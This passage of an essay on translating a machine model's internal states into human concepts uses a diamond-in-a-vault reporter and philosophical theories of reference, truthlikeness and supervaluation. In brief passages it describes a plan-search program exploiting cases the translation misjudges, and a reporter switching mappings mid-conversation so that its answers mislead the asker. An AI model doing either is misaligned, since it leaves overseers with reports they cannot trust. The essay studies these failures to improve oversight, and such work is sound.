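All of these depend on how we measure distance, which Beckers and colleagues leave to the user. A researcher who doesn't care about someone's height can give errors about height a weight of zero. This is reasonable, but the error score then applies only to the questions its designer had in mind. Throwing information away also makes consistency easy to achieve, since a human model with only one possible state would always be consistent. A later paper, *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023), treats information loss as a separate quantity.

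Small errors in the detailed model can become large ones in the answer. Beckers and colleagues prove that when an approximation comes before an abstraction, the abstraction multiplies the error by a factor that depends on the map. For yes-or-no questions this factor can be very large. If the diamond is lying on the vault's threshold, an error of 2 mm in its position can change the answer to "is it in the vault?"

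They also give an example in which the human theory can't be corrected in its own terms, which is a problem for Schaffner's approach. Suppose a guard notices a thief, which makes her sound the alarm, which makes her run to the door. If the human theory has one variable for the guard and another for the alarm, each affects the other, so no model without loops can get this right, however we change its rules. We have to split "the guard" into earlier and later stages, which changes the human vocabulary.

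To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose two translations answer the question "how hot is the hottest spot in the vault?" Translation A is always one degree too high. Translation B reports the air temperature near the door. It is exactly right in 995 of 1,000 test scenes but 100 degrees too low in the other five, when something is burning in the far corner. The vault's owner asks only when the smoke alarm sounds, which happens in 25 of the scenes, including all five fires.

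| Measure | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error over all 1,000 scenes | 1° | 0.5° |
| Chance of an error of 10° or more | 0% | 0.5% |
| Largest error | 1° | 100° |
| Average error over the 25 scenes with an alarm | 1° | 20° |

Translation B has the lower average error over all scenes but is useless to the owner. Fires make up 0.5% of the test scenes but 20% of the scenes she asks about, which is 40 times the share. In general, if no case is more than r times as common among the questions as among the tests, the average error on the questions is at most r times the average error on the tests. Here that bound is 40 × 0.5 = 20 degrees, which equals B's actual average error on her questions. The bound is useful when people ask about ordinary scenes, but worthless when they ask mainly because something looks wrong or when a search program selects plans that the translation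 misjudges.

Always using the worst case would be too strict. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70 °F. In principle, a heater could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, so that the molecules have the right average energy. If we had to allow for this, hardly any statement about a room's temperature would pass. But we know that the heater has a fan, which makes an even temperature far more likely. Beckers and colleagues therefore let researchers assign probabilities to the detailed ways of carrying out an intervention and average over them, while still taking the worst case over the simpler model's interventions.

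This works for a heater because its mechanism doesn't depend on what the owner can detect. "Somebody takes the diamond" also covers many detailed possibilities, but a competent thief will choose the one that the translation handles worst, even if past thefts were all clumsy. The owner can therefore average the translation's error over the ways a heater might warm the vault, but needs the worst-case error over the ways a thief might rob it.

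## Whether an answer given through an imperfect mapping is true

Suppose researchers have found the condition in a machine model that best fits a human concept, and it still doesn't fit exactly. The owner asks whether the diamond is there, the condition holds, and the reporter answers "yes". Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding whether such an answer is true, false or neither. Three awkward questions bring out the differences between the rules:

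- Is the diamond there? A thief has been taking its atoms one at a time, filling each gap with another carbon atom, and building a second diamond at home from the atoms he took. A one-carat diamond has about 10²² atoms, and he is halfway through.
- Did these two distant events happen at the same time? Two stars 1,000 light years apart exploded. In the Sun's frame of reference they exploded at the same moment. In a frame that moves along the line between them at 30 km/s, roughly Earth's speed around the Sun, one exploded about 36 days before the other.
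- Did the body's mass change when it sped up? A 1 kg body now moves at 0.6c. Its proper mass m is still 1 kg, but its relativistic mass γm, where γ is the factor in the formula for kinetic energy, has risen to 1.25 kg.

These questions could be hard even for a machine with a complete history of every atom, because the difficulty is in deciding what the person is asking.

### Strict falsity and near misses

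The strictest rule counts a sentence as true only if something fits the human theory exactly. Most people assume that if two events happen at the same time, they do so for everybody. In relativity, no relation between distant events fits that assumption, so under this rule "yes" is false for the two stars, and also for two alarms that ring together at opposite ends of a building.

A strict reporter would answer "no" to almost every question, which would mislead people, as it would with a network that has no counterpart for diamonds. The reporter would answer "no" to both "did the mass change?" and "did the mass stay the same?"

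Lewis let a term refer to its nearest realizer if that is near enough. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* suggests making this idea precise by replacing the theory T with a slightly weaker theory T′ that T implies, chosen so that whatever nearly realizes T exactly realizes T′. An answer that relies on an imperfect realizer of T is then exactly true, provided we take the question in the sense that T′ gives it.

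This works well for the diamond. Halfway through the theft, the stone on the pedestal has half the original atoms and has never left the vault, while the thief has only half a stone. The stone on the pedestal is clearly the nearest candidate, so "yes" is true if we count it as near enough. By the end, the thief's diamond has all the original atoms, and it is much harder to say which stone is nearest.

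The other two questions produce ties. Newtonians believed that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, and also that its momentum is its mass times its velocity v. In relativity the momentum is γmv, so proper mass satisfies only the belief about speed, and relativistic mass satisfies only the belief about momentum. Dropping either belief leaves a weaker theory with an exact realizer, and neither change is obviously smaller. Similarly, if we drop the assumption that everybody agrees about what is simultaneous, every frame fits the remaining beliefs equally well. Lewis's rule doesn't allow ties, so under it "mass" and "at the same time" refer to nothing, which brings back the strict verdict.

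### The same verdict on every mapping

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that "mass" as Newtonians used it refers partially to both proper mass and relativistic mass, and determinately to neither. On this view, a sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, and false if it is false on both.

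Thomas Kuhn had gone further than Field and held, according to *Meaning spaces*, that the reference of words like "mass" is unstable between Newton's theory and Einstein's. If the theories shared no reference at all, a Newtonian's question about mass would have no answer in relativity. On Field's account, many such questions have ordinary answers. For example, "the body had a mass of 1 kg when it was at rest" is true whether "mass" means relativistic mass or rest mass, because γ is 1 for a body at rest.

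Supervaluation extends Field's rule to any term with several candidate meanings, and philosophers also use it for vague words such as "heap". The admissible mappings are all the translations that fit the human use of a term well enough not to be ruled out. An answer is true if it is true on every admissible mapping, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others.

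On this rule, "the mass changed", "the mass stayed the same" and "momentum is mass times velocity" are each neither true nor false. But the claim that the mass stayed the same and that momentum is mass times velocity is false, because one half of it is false on each choice. The reporter therefore can't determine the verdict on a combined claim from the verdicts on its parts.

For questions about time, the admissible mappings are the possible frames of reference. The question about the stars gets no verdict, because the frames disagree. But if two alarms in the vault, ten metres apart, ring one second apart, all frames agree on which rang first. Relativity implies this agreement whenever light had time to travel from one event to the other, and light crosses ten metres in 33 billionths of a second. "They rang at exactly the same time" is therefore false on every mapping.

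For the diamond, we can include one mapping for each number k, which counts the stone as the owner's as long as at least k of its original atoms remain. On the first day of the theft almost all of these mappings give "yes", and halfway through they split. The mappings also deal with an old puzzle, in which it seems undeniable that removing one atom never makes the owner's diamond somebody else's, yet 10²² such steps lead to the conclusion that a stone with none of the original atoms is still hers. Each mapping has a cut-off, so "one of these steps is wrong" is true on every mapping, although no particular step is wrong on all of them. Critics find it odd to say that some step is wrong when we can't truly say of any particular step that it is wrong.

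Admissible mappings may rarely disagree in practice. Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, because nothing decides exactly which assumptions belong to them, but that this doesn't normally make the terms' reference indeterminate. If he is right, most questions about diamonds would get the same answer on every admissible mapping.

The rule's answers depend on which mappings are on the list, however. When a thief leaves a glass copy of the same weight, the camera image (m2), the inspector's verdict (m3) and the weight reading (m4) all give "yes". If researchers have left the lattice (m1) off the list, the reporter will wrongly answer "yes". If they include it, the reporter will answer "neither" for every theft of this kind, which is of little help to the owner.

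### Closeness to the truth

We could also accept that an answer is false and ask how far it is from the truth. For example, there are eight planets, so "nine" and "nine billion" are both false, but "nine" is much closer (*Truthlikeness*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). Oddie and Cevolani (2022) distinguish closeness from probability in *Supplement to Truthlikeness*. An astronomer who has counted the planets gives "nine" no chance of being true, although it is nearly right.

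Closeness to the truth is hard to define. Karl Popper proposed that theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every truth that B implies, B implies every falsehood that A implies, and A does strictly better on at least one count. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory is closer to the truth than another by this definition.

To see why, suppose A is false, so it implies some falsehood f. If A also implies a truth t that B doesn't, then A implies "f and t", a falsehood that B doesn't imply. If instead B implies a falsehood g that A doesn't, then B also implies "if f then g", which is true because f is false. A can't imply that truth, because A implies f and would then imply g too.

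Tichý and others therefore counted errors over a fixed list of basic facts. Miller's weather example, also from 1974, shows that this count depends on the language. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. We define "minnesotan" to mean "hot if and only if rainy", and "arizonan" to mean "hot if and only if windy". Anyone who knows whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, and vice versa, so the two vocabularies describe the same weather.

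| Forecast | In the ordinary words | Errors | In the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| B | cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| C | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

Forecast A is the most accurate of the three forecasts in the ordinary vocabulary and the least accurate in the new one. All three are false in both vocabularies, so translation preserves their truth values but not their ranking by accuracy.

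One reply, which resembles Lewis's appeal to natural properties, is that "rainy" and "windy" pick out real features of the world while "minnesotan" doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a problem with this reply. If we learn only that it is rainy, we can conclude that forecast A is closer to the truth than B if we know that the ordinary words are the right ones for counting errors, but not if we don't know which words are right. We could assign each candidate feature a probability of being real, but we would need evidence about which features are real.

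Tichý replied that the two vocabularies don't express the same propositions. Hot, rainy, windy weather differs from cold, rainy, windy weather in one basic respect in the ordinary vocabulary and in three in the new one, and he took such distances to be part of what makes a possibility the one it is. If he is right, two vocabularies with different basic terms can't be fully translated into each other, which is a problem for anyone building a translator. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, instead rejects the demand that closeness survive translation.

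Miller's new words look contrived, but their equivalents in the vault example are ordinary. Suppose the diamond is in the vault and the camera and scale are both working. One reporter answers that the diamond is gone, that the image shows a diamond and that the weight reading is right for a diamond, so it makes one error. Another answers that the diamond is gone, that the image is empty and that the weight reading is not right for a diamond, so it makes three. Now suppose researchers instead ask whether the diamond is there, whether the camera is accurate and whether the scale is accurate. The first reporter's answers imply that both devices are inaccurate, so it now makes three errors, while the second makes only one. An owner would naturally ask the questions on either list, so it's hard to see which list should be used to count errors.

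Which of two numerical answers is closer to the truth can also depend on the quantities used to state them. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, repeats an example produced by Miller's method. Two quantities x and y have the true values 0 and 1. One hypothesis predicts 0.15 and 1.225, and a rival predicts 0.1 and 1, so the rival is closer on both. Now let u = y − 2x and w = 2y − 3x, whose true values are 1 and 2. The first hypothesis gives 0.925 and 2, and the rival gives 0.8 and 1.7, so the first is now closer on both.

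Fitelson extended this to probabilities scored with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each probability and the truth (1 for true and 0 for false). *What Language Dependence Problem?* (2022) replies that his reversal relies on nonlinear transformations, which the theory he was criticizing would not allow. This reply may defend the theory, but it doesn't help a translator much, because a translation between ontologies may well have to be nonlinear.

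Anyone who reports a single accuracy score for a translation should state which questions it covers and which scale it uses. The scale matters even for a single quantity. If a beam is 10 metres long, a guess of 5 metres is closer than a guess of 16 metres when error is measured as a difference, but further off when it is measured as a ratio.

### Domains and probabilities

The question about simultaneity is much easier to answer if it specifies a frame. "They exploded at the same time in the Sun's frame" is exactly true, and a Newtonian astronomer could have accepted it. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, argues more generally that an exactly true description can survive a change of theory if it includes the relevant experimental conditions and contexts.

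An unrestricted answer can also be good enough within a domain. Below a tenth of the speed of light, proper mass and relativistic mass differ by about 0.5% at most. For events on the Earth and the Moon, switching to the frame that moves at 30 km/s changes the time between them by only about a ten-thousandth of a second. Our questions about the stars and the fast body fall outside these domains, so a reporter that answers only within such domains would decline to answer them.

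Researchers need a reason to believe that the domain extends beyond the cases they tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on physics makes a similar point about an early model of reduction by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, which required only that the new theory explain every observation the old one explained. Because the model demanded no structural link between the two theories, it couldn't justify using the old theory under given conditions. An exact derivation can, since true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Similarly, a reporter's good record on test scenes doesn't establish a domain unless something in the machine model explains the record.

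A reporter could also assign a probability to each admissible mapping and give the chance that the answer is "yes". De Blanc's translation matrix works like this, splitting the corridor's new middle square between two old squares. He distinguished an agent's uncertainty about which model is correct from its uncertainty about which state the world is in, and suggested that we might want to merge them. It seems better to keep them separate when answering questions.

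One look under the cup reveals which mapping is right for the coin, but there is nothing more to find out about the fast body. If we give each kind of mass a probability of one half, the reporter will say there is a 50% chance that the mass changed, and the asker may wait for further evidence when there is none. The average increase over the two mappings is 12.5%, which is wrong under both.

Here is how each rule treats the answer "yes" to our three questions:

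| Rule | Is the diamond there? | Did the stars explode at the same time? | Did the mass change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | false | false | false |
| Nearest realizer | true, if the stone is near enough | false, because the frames tie | false, because the two masses tie |
| Every admissible mapping | neither | neither | neither |
| Closeness to the truth | right about half the atoms | exact, or 36 days off | right for one mass, wrong for the other |
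| Truth within a domain | no answer | no answer | no answer |
| Probability over mappings | depends on the weight given to each cut-off | close to 0, since few frames make them exactly simultaneous | 50%, with equal weights |

### Reasoning from translated answers

People draw conclusions from the answers they get, so it matters whether true answers are closed under logic, meaning that whatever follows from them is also true.

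Truth on every admissible mapping passes this test. Each mapping makes every sentence either true or false, so the usual rules of logic hold within each one. But the reporter has to use the same mappings for the whole conversation. If it chose whichever mapping made each answer easiest, it could say that the fast body still has a mass of 1 kg, meaning proper mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, meaning relativistic mass. The asker would then calculate a momentum of 0.6 (in units of kg times c), when the correct value is 0.75.

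Lewis's rule is also closed under logic if the reporter keeps the same realizers throughout. A long chain of nearly correct steps can end far from the truth, as it does with the 10²² atoms, so closeness to the truth is not closed under logic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes the rule that nobody should believe a claim more strongly than any of its logical consequences. If a single answer has a probability of 99%, anything it implies therefore has a probability of at least 99%. But an argument with several premises loses certainty at each one. If the reporter translates each step of a 50-step argument correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all 50 are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

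| Each step correct | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Translation errors are probably not independent. If each of the 50 steps has a 1% chance of error, the chance that all of them are correct is 61% when errors are independent, 50% when no two errors ever occur together, and 99% when they all occur together. In the last case, the errors might all fall on the one day in a hundred when a thief is at work, so the argument would fail when the owner most needs it. The conclusion can also be true when a step is wrong, so the chance that it is true may be higher than the chance that every step is correct.

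The machine could instead reason in its own variables and translate only the conclusion, with a 1% chance of a translation error. But then a person couldn't check the reasoning. Someone who wants to read all 50 steps has to accept a 39% chance that at least one of them is mistranslated.

Fitelson also shows that a reporter that asserts a value for a quantity is committed to whatever follows about related quantities, while one that gives an average is committed only to what follows through linear relations. For example, suppose a 2 kg body is equally likely to be standing still or moving at 20 m/s. Its average speed is 10 m/s, which would give a kinetic energy of 100 joules, but its average kinetic energy is 200 joules. The reporter should therefore make clear whether a number is an assertion or an average.

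### What a translated answer should report

A bare "yes" is the easiest answer to use, but the asker can't tell whether the answer would still be "yes" under another reasonable reading of the question. The reporter should therefore say whether the verdict depends on the choice of mapping. It should also state the domain in which the verdict holds, because the asker will apply it to other times and cases.

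For the stolen atoms, a good answer would be that a diamond is on the pedestal, that it has never left, and that half of its atoms are replacements, so whether it is still the owner's diamond depends on how much the original atoms matter to her. The replacement doesn't affect how the stone looks or how well it cuts glass. For the fast body, a good answer would be that its proper mass stayed the same, that its relativistic mass rose by 25%, and that the choice between the two rarely matters below a tenth of the speed of light.

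To use an answer that depends on the mapping, the asker has to understand the rival mappings well enough to choose between them, and there may be thousands. The reporter could group the mappings by the answer they give and describe one example from each group, or it could ask what she wants the answer for. A diamond's owner who wants to cut glass needs a different mapping from one who wants her grandmother's stone back. If the owner would call the police under either mapping, she can ignore the difference.

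A probability gives her one number to act on, but she can't tell from it how much of the doubt is about the vault and how much is about the word "diamond". Two numbers would be better, one for the probability of each verdict given a mapping and one for how much the mappings disagree. A measure of closeness needs a scale, so she has to decide which errors matter before she asks. A refusal to answer protects her from a false "yes", but if the reporter refuses often, she'll learn to ignore it.

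Stating the domain is probably the most useful addition and the hardest to get right. If the reporter answers "yes, unless somebody has tampered with the camera", the owner still has to find out whether somebody has. The reporter can try to check this for her, but it must then translate "tampered", which brings back the problem of unlisted realizers.
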